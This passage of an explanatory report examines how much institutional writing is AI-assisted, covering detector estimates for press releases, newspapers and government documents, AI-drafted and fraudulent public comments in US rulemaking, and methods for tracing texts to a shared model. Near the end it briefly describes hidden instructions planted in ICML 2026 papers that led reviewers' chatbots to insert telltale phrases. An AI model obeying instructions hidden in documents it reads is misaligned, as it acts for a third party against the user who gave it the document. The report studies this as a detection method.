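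Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that American AI writing appears mainly in publications downstream of policy work, while Chinese AI writing appears closer to it. Their evidence for the American claim is fairly good. Serving officers and defence researchers write most of *Military Review*, and DARPA's news mostly publicises research programmes. Their evidence for the Chinese claim comes largely from the Cyberspace Administration, which writes China's rules for generative AI. But the sample from its website mixes binding rules with news and commentary, and one of the documents Pangram scored as entirely AI-generated is an essay praising a new policy. In the series of formal documents from the State Council and the ministries, the average score was at most 1 percent. Chinese officials may therefore be using models mainly to explain policy rather than to write it, much like their American counterparts.

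Besides the general weaknesses of detectors, Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that few independent tests have measured Pangram's accuracy on Chinese text, so a difference between the countries may partly reflect how accurate the detector is in each language. AI text in a document may also come from the staff who produce it and reveal little about the officials who make the decisions.

Pew Research Center flagged roughly 1 percent of .gov web pages, which fits with the low averages for formal documents, though many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. Other official records have started to change. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite a March 2026 Epoch AI analysis that extended this kind of measurement to federal court opinions, clinical trial registries and executives' prepared remarks on earnings calls. It found little sign of AI writing in the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange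 Commission.

Courts also receive AI-written text from the public. According to MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), Anand Shah and Joshua Levy ran 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through Pangram to test whether AI was behind an increase in lawsuits by people without a lawyer, and the share flagged as AI-written rose. A judge who uses a model to summarise such a filing could then be relying on one model to describe an argument written by another.

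### Which figures can be compared

The main results fall into four groups according to what the researchers counted:

| Text | Period | What was counted | Method | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate releases on Newswire | September 2024 | Sentences | Mixture model | 23.8% | Liang and colleagues |
| Corporate releases on PR Newswire | September 2024 | Sentences | Mixture model | 16.5% | Liang and colleagues |
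| UN press releases | July–September 2024 | Sentences | Mixture model | 13.7% | Liang and colleagues |
| Consumer complaints | August 2024 | Sentences | Mixture model | 17.7% | Liang and colleagues |
| Job postings, small firms | July–October 2023 | Sentences | Mixture model | 5–10%, depending on the job | Liang and colleagues |
| Corporate releases on PR Newswire | August 2025 to June 2026 | Releases with any AI text | Pangram | 22%, rising to 48% | Aerts |
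| US newspaper articles | June–September 2025 | Articles with any AI text | Pangram | 9.1% | Russell and colleagues |
| Opinion pieces, three national papers | June–September 2025 | Articles with any AI text | Pangram | 4.56% | Russell and colleagues |
| News articles, same three papers | June–September 2025 | Articles with any AI text | Pangram | 0.71% | Russell and colleagues |
| Local newspapers | 2023–2024 against 2020–2022 | Articles classed as fully AI-generated | Two of three detectors | 10.07-fold rise | Ansari and colleagues |
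| Ten US and Chinese government series | January–April 2026 | Average AI fraction per document | Pangram | 0–14% | Atkinson and O'Bryan |

The 24 percent for Newswire is a share of sentences and the 9 percent for newspapers is a share of articles, so the two figures do not establish that press releases rely on models almost three times as much as newspapers do. As a share of sentences, the newspaper figure would be between 5.2 percent, if the mixed articles contained almost no AI text, and 9.1 percent, if they were almost entirely AI text. As a share of documents, the Newswire figure could be anywhere from about 24 to 100 percent.

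Those conversions would widen the gap, so the difference in units alone doesn't undermine the ranking, but the difference in methods does. For the computer science abstracts from 2023, the mixture model's figures were roughly twice Pangram's. A similar disagreement over press releases could produce most of the difference between 24 and 9 percent even if companies and newspapers used models equally. The newspaper articles are also about a year newer.

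Comparing figures from the same method is safer. Pangram detected AI text in 22 percent of PR Newswire releases in August 2025 and in 9.1 percent of newspaper articles that summer, so press releases probably did contain it more often. The size of the gap is less certain, because Russell and colleagues used version 2.0 of the detector, and a later version that recognises more mixed text would raise the figure for releases.

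However, the newer count of press releases, the count of newspaper articles and the government figures all come from one detector, Pangram. Aerts wrote for the company, its developers Emi and Spero co-wrote the newspaper study, and it helped to fund Atkinson and O'Bryan. If Pangram misses a certain style of AI writing, all three results will be too low, and comparing them would not reveal the error. The finding that local newspapers use models more than major newspapers do has firmer support, because Ansari and colleagues reached it without Pangram.

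### From a press release to a news story

Suppose a hospital's press office has a chatbot draft a release about a new treatment, and the draft leaves out that the trial had only 40 patients. A reporter at a small newspaper pastes the release into the same chatbot and asks for a 300-word story. The story can't mention the trial's size unless the reporter learns it elsewhere, and the chatbot may cut other caveats to save space. Someone who reads both may think the newspaper has confirmed the hospital's account.

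Most of this dependence is older than chatbots, and health stories have long tended to repeat exaggerations from the press releases they are based on. If the reporter in the example had copied the release by hand, the story would have confirmed its claims no better. A shared model removes further evidence when it replaces independent work the reporter would have done, such as asking how many patients took part. It can also link sources that were otherwise independent, for example if a rival hospital's press office asks the same chatbot to comment on the treatment.

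Russell and colleagues found one possible example of such a chain in an article in the *Calexico Chronicle*, a local paper in California. Pangram classed the article as human-written, but a quotation in it about a school grant appeared to be AI-generated. They think the reporter probably got the quotation from a source and may not have known how it was produced. It would be harder to tell when a newspaper has printed an AI-written release almost unchanged, because Pangram will flag the article even if nobody in the newsroom used a model. An unknown part of the 9.1 percent could therefore reflect press offices' use of models.

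None of these researchers matched press releases to the stories based on them to measure AI text in both, so the separate percentages don't show how often the two overlap. For example, if every newspaper article were based on one press release, and 22 percent of the releases and 9.1 percent of the articles contained AI text, both could contain it in anywhere from zero to 9.1 percent of cases. The overlap would be zero if only reporters who received human-written releases used a model, and 9.1 percent if every flagged article came from a flagged release. If AI use in the two were independent, the overlap would be 2 percent (0.22 × 0.091).

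To narrow that range, researchers would have to match each story to its press release, for example by searching for shared passages, and then run a detector on the release and on the parts of the story that the reporter did not copy. They would also need pairs from before ChatGPT to see how much newspapers already took from releases. The uncopied parts would often be short, and detectors make more mistakes on short texts, so even this design would be more reliable for totals than for individual stories.

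## Public comments and the counting of independent voices

Before a US federal agency adopts a rule, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to publish a proposal and invite comments, a procedure called notice and comment. Anyone can take part, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues explain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). The comments can inform the agency about the rule, but journalists and campaigners also cite the number of comments as a measure of public opinion.

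### What an agency has to answer

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises other agencies on procedure, sets out their duties in handling public comments in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). An agency must consider the relevant points in the comments, and courts expect it to respond to any comment that raises a significant issue. Reeve Bull, the Conference's research director, said in Federal News Network's *Agencies are looking for effective ways to deal with mass comments* that an agency can reject a suggestion if it gives a reasoned explanation.

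If a hospital comments that a proposed deadline falls before it can buy the required equipment, that one comment may oblige the agency to respond, and 10,000 copies would raise the same issue. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the Act does not require agencies to consider the number of comments. The Act doesn't forbid it either, and the Conference took no position on how much weight numbers should have.

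Evidence is mixed on whether agencies respond in practice to the number of comments. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied specific requirements in rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA revised 62.3 percent of the requirements that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 percent of those that at least one supported, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits poorly with the idea that the EPA counts comments as votes. But Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which agencies responded to both the number and the content of comments.

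### Independence for evidence and for opinion

Public comments used as evidence about a rule need the same evidential independence as peer reviews, at least on facts such as how long hospital equipment takes to install. Independence matters much less for legal arguments, which the agency can check for itself.

When an agency uses comments to gauge public opinion, identical comments can still count separately, like signatures on a petition. The agency needs to know that each person exists, holds the view and agreed to send the comment. Even then, the total covers only people who chose to comment, often because a campaign contacted them, so 10,000 genuine comments against a rule show that 10,000 people oppose it, but not that most people do.

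### Form letters and fabricated comments

Form letters can account for most of the comments on a proposal. When the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised its guidance on regulatory analysis, it received 4,494 comments, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center counted only 185 as unique and substantive. Many form letters come from real supporters. The study *Public Pressure* used plagiarism-detection methods to match millions of comments to campaigns and found that public interest organisations had mobilised most of the comments.

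In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments as it was repealing net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). The broadband industry funded a campaign that submitted 8.5 million fake comments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021), and its contractors used real people's names and addresses without their consent. Another 9.3 million fake comments opposed the repeal. Most came from a 19-year-old student whose software invented names, according to the Federalist Society's *Deceased Commenters and Other Problems*.

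About four in five comments were therefore useless as evidence of public opinion. The FCC could still consider their arguments, because a false name doesn't make an argument wrong. But a false name does matter when a comment relies on personal experience, such as a claim to have lost a business because of the rules.

*Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (Administrative Conference of the United States, 2021) distinguishes mass comments, which arrive in unusually large numbers, from comments that software generated and comments submitted under someone else's name. One campaign can involve all three. The Conference's recommendations, which drew on this report, define a comment as computer-generated if software produced its "substantive content". In *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024), Revesz, who then ran the White House office that reviews regulations, defined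 the term more broadly to cover comments that a computer tool generated "in part or in full". If a nurse gives a chatbot three objections and asks it to write a letter, the resulting comment is computer-generated by Revesz's definition, but arguably not by the Conference's.

### A total that anyone could inflate

Even the number of comments received could be wrong. Until September 2026, the comment form on Regulations.gov, the main federal website for comments, asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities it represented. The site added their answer to the total, up to 999,999 for a single comment. Marcum and Haddad demonstrated the problem in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) by submitting one comment on a public lands proposal that had 310 comments. By the next day, the site showed over a million.

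News outlets had reported about 500,000 comments on OMB's proposed changes to federal grant rules. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) gives the figures as 496,606 received and 164,654 posted, and treats the smaller number as the true count. In July, Marcum and Haddad had guessed too low, thinking the true number was probably close to the 50,000 or so posted by then.

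The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September and relabelled the total on 10 September, but it did not correct the old totals. An aircraft maintenance order still showed 656,575 comments received and four posted, although such orders usually attract only a handful.

A gap between the two numbers does not prove manipulation. The EPA often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules, Marcum and Haddad found that the two numbers were close for most rules. The question on the form also had a legitimate use, because it let an organisation submit one file on behalf of many supporters. Without it, a petition with 50,000 signatures presumably counts as one submission. The new total is therefore a more accurate count of submissions, but it still does not show how many people took part.

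### How software groups near-duplicates

Agencies use software to group similar comments so that staff can read one example from each group. Revesz describes an agency that reduced 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones this way. One common method divides each comment into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. The similarity of two comments, called the Jaccard similarity, is then

J = sequences in both comments / sequences in either comment

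A 100-word letter has 96 five-word sequences. If a supporter changes one word in the middle, five sequences change and 91 remain. Together, the two versions contain 101 distinct sequences, so J is 91/101, or 0.90. If the supporter instead adds a 20-word personal sentence at the end, J is 96/116, or 0.83. A threshold of 0.8 would put all three versions in one group.

A million comments make about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare in full. An algorithm called MinHash assigns each sequence a random-looking number, which is the same wherever that sequence appears, and keeps only the lowest number in each comment. The probability that two comments have the same lowest number is J, because every sequence in the pair is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the comments match only if both contain that sequence. Repeating this with 100 different numberings gives a good estimate of J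 from 100 numbers per comment, and the software can skip pairs that have none of these numbers in common. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used MinHash to group campaign letters in a collection of 42.3 million federal comments.

The method works because most people barely change a form letter. If a language model changes every fifth word, 80 percent of the words are still the same, but no five-word sequence survives and J falls to zero. A campaign can ask a model for a fresh version for each supporter at almost no cost. The table shows how four sets of 1,000 comments would then compare:

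| How the 1,000 comments came about | Distinct arguments or experiences | People expressing a view | Groups the software finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people sign one form letter | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| A model rewords the letter for each of 1,000 people | 1 | 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| A model rewords the letter for 1,000 invented people | 1 | 0 | Up to 1,000 |
| 1,000 people describe their own experiences with a model's help | Up to 1,000 | 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |

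Brookings' *Robotic Rulemaking* warns that varied comments will strain agencies' tools and could slow rulemaking, which might appeal to a rule's opponents.

Software that compares the meaning of comments can recover some of the lost information. Spangher and colleagues had a language model extract the specific claims from comments, and an agency could use such a list to see that 1,000 differently worded letters make the same point. The agency would then know how many arguments it had to answer, but not how many people were behind them or whether the letters had a common origin, since unconnected people often make the same point.

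### Campaigns suspected of using AI

In the best-known case, the South Coast Air Quality Management District in Southern California proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. The district received more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Its board rejected the plan 7 to 5 in June 2025. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report republished by Government Technology, says agency insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the vote.

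Nobody has established that a model wrote the comments, despite the headline. The report says it was unclear how the campaign used AI. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive later denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Planning Magazine reports that the district looked at language patterns and metadata but did not conclude that the comments were AI-generated.

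The evidence is stronger that some comments used people's names without their permission. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed their comments and three knew nothing about them. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent, and people who reply to such a message may not be typical. Staff also found several messages that came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people.

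The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Almost 40 local governments opposed the plan, according to the consultant who ran the campaign, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (March 2026) reported calls for a state investigation.

Takemura describes similar complaints elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that regulators had received through Speak4, another firm that advertises AI tools. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the named constituents had not sent them. CiviClick had also worked on that campaign. In both cases, the false names are better documented than any use of a language model. In a June 2026 report quoted in Political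 Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), Bloomberg described AI as a frequent tool in recent comment campaigns on energy projects and environmental rules, but that description does not include a rate.

### How common AI-written comments are

Researchers have counted AI-written comments only in a few individual proceedings, and no published estimate covers federal rulemaking as a whole. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* used the AI-text detector Pangram to check 144 comments from two FCC proceedings. Pangram classified 131 as fully human-written and two as fully AI-generated, and found some signs of AI in the other 11. Most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, so the result is weak evidence about mass campaigns. The estimates for consumer complaints are not a substitute, because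 people write complaints about their own disputes with a company.

Anyone making a wider estimate would first have to decide what to count. Suppose a proposal receives 900 copies of one model-drafted letter and 100 different comments written by people. AI wrote 90 percent of the comments but only 1 percent of the distinct texts (1 of 101). The sample also matters, because a few proposals attract a large share of all comments. A random sample of comments would consist largely of campaign letters, while a random sample of proposals could miss the big campaigns. Many comments are also hard to collect as text. Fan and Yao found that 56.8 percent of EPA comments consisted only of an attachment.

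### Real people with help and people who do not exist

Using a model to write a comment is not in itself deceptive. Revesz notes that generative AI could help people who are new to the regulatory process, and Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that it could help the public understand complex rules. A care worker may know why a staffing rule would fail on night shifts but be unable to read a 200-page proposal or write like a lawyer. If a model helps her explain the problem, the agency learns a fact it might otherwise have missed. Discarding every comment a detector flags would exclude her, while companies could still pay lawyers to write theirs.

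The benefit is smaller if the model also supplies the arguments. When Spangher and colleagues asked models how proposed rules should change, only 18 to 30 percent of the feedback matched comments that people had made. The models' points were broad and lacked the evidence and personal experience found in human comments. If a thousand real, sincere people ask a model what to say, their comments may add little to what the agency could learn by asking the model once.

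Invented commenters require a different remedy, because analyzing a comment's text cannot show that its author exists. Regulations.gov uses reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated submissions, but a person who passes it can still paste in a model's text under someone else's name. The South Coast district has considered a secure portal and human verification for all submissions. An agency could also email a random sample of commenters to confirm their submissions, but it would learn little if few responded, as in California, where five people replied. Stricter identity checks would make the count more reliable but could deter some people whom AI assistance might otherwise help to take part.

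Agencies have begun to use models too. Spangher and colleagues report that at least seven federal agencies use AI tools to help analyse comments. The Administrative Conference began a study of such tools in 2026, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). A commenter and the official who summarises the comment may therefore rely on the same model.

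## Tracing texts to the same model

Estimates of prevalence set only an upper limit on how often two sources share a model, because a press office and a newspaper may use different ones. To identify which model produced a text, researchers look for traces of it in the text's style or mistakes.

### How often a random pair shares a model

Two texts share a model only if both are LLM-assisted and both authors picked the same model. Let a and b be the assisted shares of two corpora. Let sᵢ be model i's share of the assisted texts in the first corpus, and tᵢ its share in the second. For one text drawn at random from each corpus, the probability of a shared model is

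P = a × b × Σ sᵢtᵢ

As an invented illustration, suppose that 20 percent of one corpus and 10 percent of another are assisted, and that three models hold 60, 25 and 15 percent of use in both. The sum is 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445, so

P = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.445 = 0.0089

or about 0.9 percent. Both texts are assisted in 2 percent of pairs, and fewer than half of those pairs share a model. The result rises quickly with prevalence. If 80 percent of both corpora were assisted, 28 percent of pairs would share a model.

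However, an editor or reader usually compares texts about the same paper or event, which are not random pairs. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that authors at ICML 2026 chose whether their reviewers could use a model, so all the reviewers of a paper worked under the same rule. Suppose that reviewers use a model for 40 percent of the reviews on half of the papers and for none on the other half. Overall, 20 percent of reviews are assisted, and two reviews drawn at random are both assisted 4 percent of the time. Two reviews of the same paper are both assisted 8 percent of the time (half of 0.4 × 0.4).

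The choice of model can cluster too. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, mention in-house systems such as the University of Michigan's UM GPT and JPMorgan's LLM Suite. Two departments of one university may issue separate statements but have access to the same system. In the invented example, clustering could raise the 0.9 percent to as much as 10 percent if every assisted text in the second corpus were paired with a text from the same model.

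Texts on the same subject also resemble each other when people write them without a model. *Stop Automating Peer Review* compared numerical representations of human ICLR reviews and found an average similarity of 0.811 between reviews of the same paper and 0.470 between reviews of different papers. The baseline for judging the similarity of two reports on one event is therefore the similarity between reports on that event written without a model.

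### What gives a model away

Model attribution means working out which model or model family produced a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per system and tested it on the rest. It identified the right system 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

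To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues retrained it on texts with some features removed. With the words in random order, accuracy was still 88.9 percent, so most of the signal lies in which words a model uses. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Layout also helps, since the classifier still reached 73.1 percent when they replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only formatting such as headings, lists and bold type.

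Some of the signal survives rewriting. Classifiers were 91.4 percent accurate on answers that GPT-4o mini had paraphrased, 91.8 percent on answers it had translated into Chinese, and 58.1 percent on answers it had summarized. These results overstate how well the method would work on published articles, because Sun and colleagues trained each classifier on answers rewritten in the same way as the test answers. Someone tracing a published article doesn't know how its author reworked the text.

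### New subjects, new versions and missing models

A classifier learns from the models and topics available when researchers train it. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) built ATLAS, a method meant to cope better when these change. They lightly fine-tuned separate copies of one open language model, each to predict text from one of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). To trace a new text, ATLAS calculates how probable each word is under each copy, limits the influence of any single word, and picks the family with the best average.

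Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on the oldest of four versions from each model family, using news, encyclopedia entries, academic writing and product reviews. Its accuracy was 99.72 percent on more text of the same kinds from the same versions. Accuracy fell to 97.97 percent on patents and answers to technical questions, and to 84.30 percent on text from newer versions of the models. When both the kind of text and the version were new, it was 74.27 percent, compared with 65.27 percent for Sun and colleagues' method.

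Classifiers can also pick up the conditions of an experiment instead of a model's style. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Żatuchin (2026) used a classifier to tell five commercial systems apart with 97.84 percent accuracy from the first 800 characters of an answer. Żatuchin then held out the answers collected with web search on, many of which responded to prompts that asked for sources. The classifier attributed none of the 120 Grok answers in this group to Grok.

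Attribution gets even harder when the true source is not among the candidates. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier labelled 82.8 percent of Grok's answers as ChatGPT. Ko and colleagues had a version of ATLAS choose among GPT, Claude and Gemini for texts from Chinese models. It assigned 85.2 percent of Kimi-K2.6's texts to Claude and 90.6 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT.

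One possible reason for such resemblance is that developers train some models on the output of others. When Sun and colleagues trained two base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, the accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. But Ko and colleagues do not assume that the Chinese models learned from Claude or GPT. So two texts labelled "Claude" may come from the same model, from two related models, or from two unrelated models that write alike.

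Radvand and colleagues avoid the list by testing whether one named model could have written a text. They use the probability that the model gives to each successive word or word fragment to calculate how surprising the text is on average. If the model wrote the text, this average settles near a level that they can work out from the model's probabilities, but it settles elsewhere if the text came from a sufficiently different source. They prove that the risk of error shrinks exponentially with length, so if a passage leaves a 10 percent risk, one twice as long leaves roughly 1 percent. The proof doesn't help distinguish between two models whose probabilities are almost the same, and the test requires access to the model, or at least a large number of samples from it.

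### Close relatives and reworked text

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested how well a classifier can tell apart models from the same family in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. For pairs of Llama models, their main classifier was right 61 to 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Confusing two Llama models matters little if an investigator wants to know whether two institutions rely on the same family, but it matters more if the investigator wants to know whether both used the same version.

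The task given to the model matters more. A classifier choosing among eight model families was right on 95 percent of arguments and advice and 85 percent of explanations, but on only 36 percent of texts that models had rewritten and 39 percent of those they had combined from several supplied sources. Rewriting and combining leave less room for a model's own habits. These tasks also resemble the work of press officers and reporters, and most requests for writing help concern existing text. The two low figures are based on 40 prompts each. The classifier was also trained on other sets of prompts, so one trained for these tasks might do better.

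In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) trained classifiers on reworked text. They had models from four families polish 2,000 real abstracts written before ChatGPT came out. The classifiers were right about 80 to 90 percent of the time when choosing between two candidates, but only about 60 percent of the time with four.

For two texts, an investigator wants to know whether a matching label means a matching model. The table works this out from the published accuracies, assuming that wrong guesses fall evenly on the other candidates:

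| Text | Candidates | Accuracy | Labels match if the model is the same | Labels match if the models differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers, Sun and colleagues | 5 | 97.1% | 94% | 1% |
| Open-ended answers, Modarres and colleagues | 8 | 81.4% | 67% | 5% |
| New subjects and versions, Ko and colleagues | 5 | 74.3% | 57% | 11% |
| Polished abstracts, Geng and colleagues | 4 | about 60% | 41% | 20% |
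| Rewritten text, Modarres and colleagues | 8 | 35.9% | 19% | 12% |

For chat answers, a match is about 66 times as likely when the texts come from the same model as when they come from different ones. For rewritten text, it is only 1.6 times as likely, so a match is very weak evidence of a shared model. Real errors are also uneven, since text from unfamiliar models tends to be labeled "ChatGPT", which would produce more false matches than the table shows.

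As with detectors, one can correct the total without knowing which matches are real. If 31 percent of assisted pairs had matching labels under the conditions of Ko and colleagues' hardest test, the share from a common family would be

(0.31 − 0.11) / (0.57 − 0.11) = 0.43

For rewritten text, the matching share would rise only from 12 percent with no shared model use to 19 percent with complete shared use, so a small error in either figure would cause a large error in the estimate.

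Human editing would weaken attribution further, but a model did the paraphrasing in Modarres and colleagues' experiments, so they don't show by how much. Accuracy fell from 81.4 to 77.9 percent when the model paraphrased a third of the sentences, and to 71.9 percent when it paraphrased all of them. It fell to 55.9 percent when the researchers also removed formatting, punctuation and the first and last words. With only 50 words of such text, accuracy was between 22 and 27 percent, so a review that keeps two sentences of a chatbot's draft would be hard to trace to a model.

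A text produced with several models has no single correct label. Suppose two reviewers get their criticisms from Claude, and one has ChatGPT polish the wording. A classifier based on style may attribute one review to Claude and the other to ChatGPT, missing the common source of their criticisms. It can also trace two reviews to the same model because ChatGPT polished both, even though the reviewers formed their opinions on their own.

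### Updates and outages as natural experiments

Because their classifiers mislabeled many human abstracts as model-written, Geng and colleagues instead estimated each model's share of a whole corpus. They divided each word's frequency by the frequency expected from its trend before ChatGPT, then looked for the mix of human and model text that best explained all the ratios. For example, suppose model A uses one word three times as often as people do, model B uses another word twice as often, and each uses the other's word as often as people do. If the first word is now 20 percent above its trend and the second is 10 percent above, each model accounts for a tenth of the text.

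When Geng and colleagues used about 2,700 common words, the estimated share of text in the style of GPT-3.5 rose and then fell. Shares like this could supply the sᵢ and tᵢ in the formula for a shared model. But the split between models is less certain than the total, because the shares changed erratically when the researchers used only function words such as "the" and "of".

The replacement of old models is also a natural experiment. Geng and colleagues found that "together" became much rarer in arXiv abstracts and then rapidly more common, probably because older and newer models use it at different rates. "Furthermore" rose sharply and then fell back almost to its earlier trend. Every model they tested strongly favours "furthermore" except GPT-5 nano, from August 2025. As with the Korean verb for "contribute", authors' changing tastes hardly explain such reversals, which suggest that many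 authors relied on similar models.

To link particular institutions to the same model, a researcher would have to check whether their texts change after one company's update while texts from institutions using another company's model do not. Geng and colleagues instead pooled authors from all over the world. Rival companies also release models close together, which makes the comparison harder. Two models in the study, one from DeepSeek and one from Google, came out in the same month.

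An outage would give a sharper test, because access stops at a known hour. If reviewers normally use a chatbot for 20 percent of reviews, and the failed service accounts for 60 percent of that use, the assisted share should drop to 8 percent during the outage. It would drop less if reviewers switched to another chatbot or waited. If two reviews of the same paper also had fewer criticisms in common during the outage, that would be good evidence that the service had been causing some of the overlap. The method needs texts written and submitted within hours, so it suits reviews at a deadline better than government reports.

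### Shared mistakes

Teachers who suspect copying look for identical wrong answers, since good students all give the same right ones. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), turned this idea into a formula for databases that may have copied from each other. Let ε (epsilon) be the chance that an independent answer is wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and c the share of its answers that a copier copies. Each comparison then multiplies the odds that two sources are dependent:

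same right answer: (1 − ε + cε) / (1 − ε)

same wrong answer: (cn + ε − cε) / ε

different answers: 1 − c

With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, these factors are 1.2, about 40 and 0.2. Suppose that two sources have a 10 percent chance of being dependent before anyone compares them. Sharing five right answers raises that chance to only 22 percent, but sharing three right answers and two wrong ones raises it to 99.7 percent. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources both name Atlantic City as the capital of New Jersey, and this shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 49. Sharing a correct capital multiplies them by 1.01.

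Two newspapers that use the same chatbot may be dependent even if they do not copy from each other. Dong and colleagues count sources as dependent if they draw on a common third source, and their formula also gives a high probability of dependence in that case. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes a closer parallel, in which sources make related errors because they extract facts with similar software rules.

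The formula's main weakness here is n, the number of wrong answers that people might plausibly give. The formula assumes that independent errors are spread evenly over them. If only two wrong answers are tempting, the factor for a shared error falls from 40 to 8. A popular misconception is therefore much weaker evidence of a common source than a made-up statistic. Some errors are also common to several models, so two texts can share an error even if they came from different models.

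Someone also has to know which answers are wrong, and copying can hide that. Dong and colleagues give an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two sources copy from a third, and a majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Their method alternates between estimating the truth and estimating the copying, and gets all five right.

### Invented references

A reference to a paper that doesn't exist should be excellent for tracing texts to the same model, because two authors are unlikely to invent the same title independently. Such references have become more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites an audit that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in four collections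 of papers. They treated the rate of untraceable references before ChatGPT as ordinary error and attributed the excess since then to language models. They estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Neither figure measures how often two papers contain the same invented reference, and Zhao and colleagues' method tends to miss such cases. They accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so their count would leave out an invented title that enough papers had cited.

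Identical fabricated references may also be rare among papers on different topics. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a 2025 article on a urological operation in which 60 percent of the 30 references checked were fabricated, each tailored to the article's narrow subject. A match is more likely when two people ask a model about the same thing, for example when two agencies commission reports on one drug. Readers most need to know about a common source in such cases.

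A match still wouldn't prove that the common source was a model. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian aarontay examined a non-existent paper with 43 citations on Google Scholar. Some came from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, though aarontay warns that the dates may be unreliable. Authors copy references from each other's bibliographies, and a chatbot with web search can cite a false reference it finds on a journal's page. CIDRAP also reports signs of paper mills, companies that sell manuscripts. To trace a reference to a model, an investigator would have to rule out these explanations and check whether the model produces the same title when asked about the topic without web access.

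### Hidden marks in the ICML papers

The hidden instructions in the ICML 2026 papers, which made chatbots insert telltale phrases, are another kind of tracer. *Stop Automating Peer Review* reports that the organisers flagged about 1 percent of all reviews for breaking a ban on language models that those reviewers had agreed to, and rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of submissions. These were presumably the reviewers' own papers. Kim, Deng and colleagues' figure of 1.5 percent is a share of only the reviews under the ban.

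A planted phrase is better evidence about a single review than a style score, because a reviewer is very unlikely to write it by chance. It shows that someone gave the PDF to a chatbot and used part of the output. It doesn't show which chatbot, since any model that follows the planted instruction produces the same phrase. If two reviews of one paper contain the phrase, both reviewers used a model, but not necessarily the same one.

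Model providers could make their text traceable by adding a watermark, a slight shift in word choice that follows a pattern only someone with the rule can detect. Radvand and colleagues point out that this requires the providers' cooperation, and cite an internal OpenAI survey in which about 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

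### What logs and disclosure could settle

A provider's logs could show whether two reviewers uploaded the same paper to the same version of a model, along with their prompts and the model's outputs. An investigator could compare those outputs with the reviews to find criticisms that came from the model even if the reviewers had reworded them, which no analysis of style can do reliably.

Searching the logs would seriously harm privacy, because they would reveal who wrote anonymous reviews, along with unpublished research and, for journalists, perhaps the names of confidential sources. Releasing only totals would not fully solve this. If a provider reported that three accounts had uploaded a paper with three reviewers, the editor might conclude that all three reviewers had used the model, although some of the accounts could belong to the paper's authors. The search would also need every major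 provider to take part, and it would miss open models that people run on their own computers.

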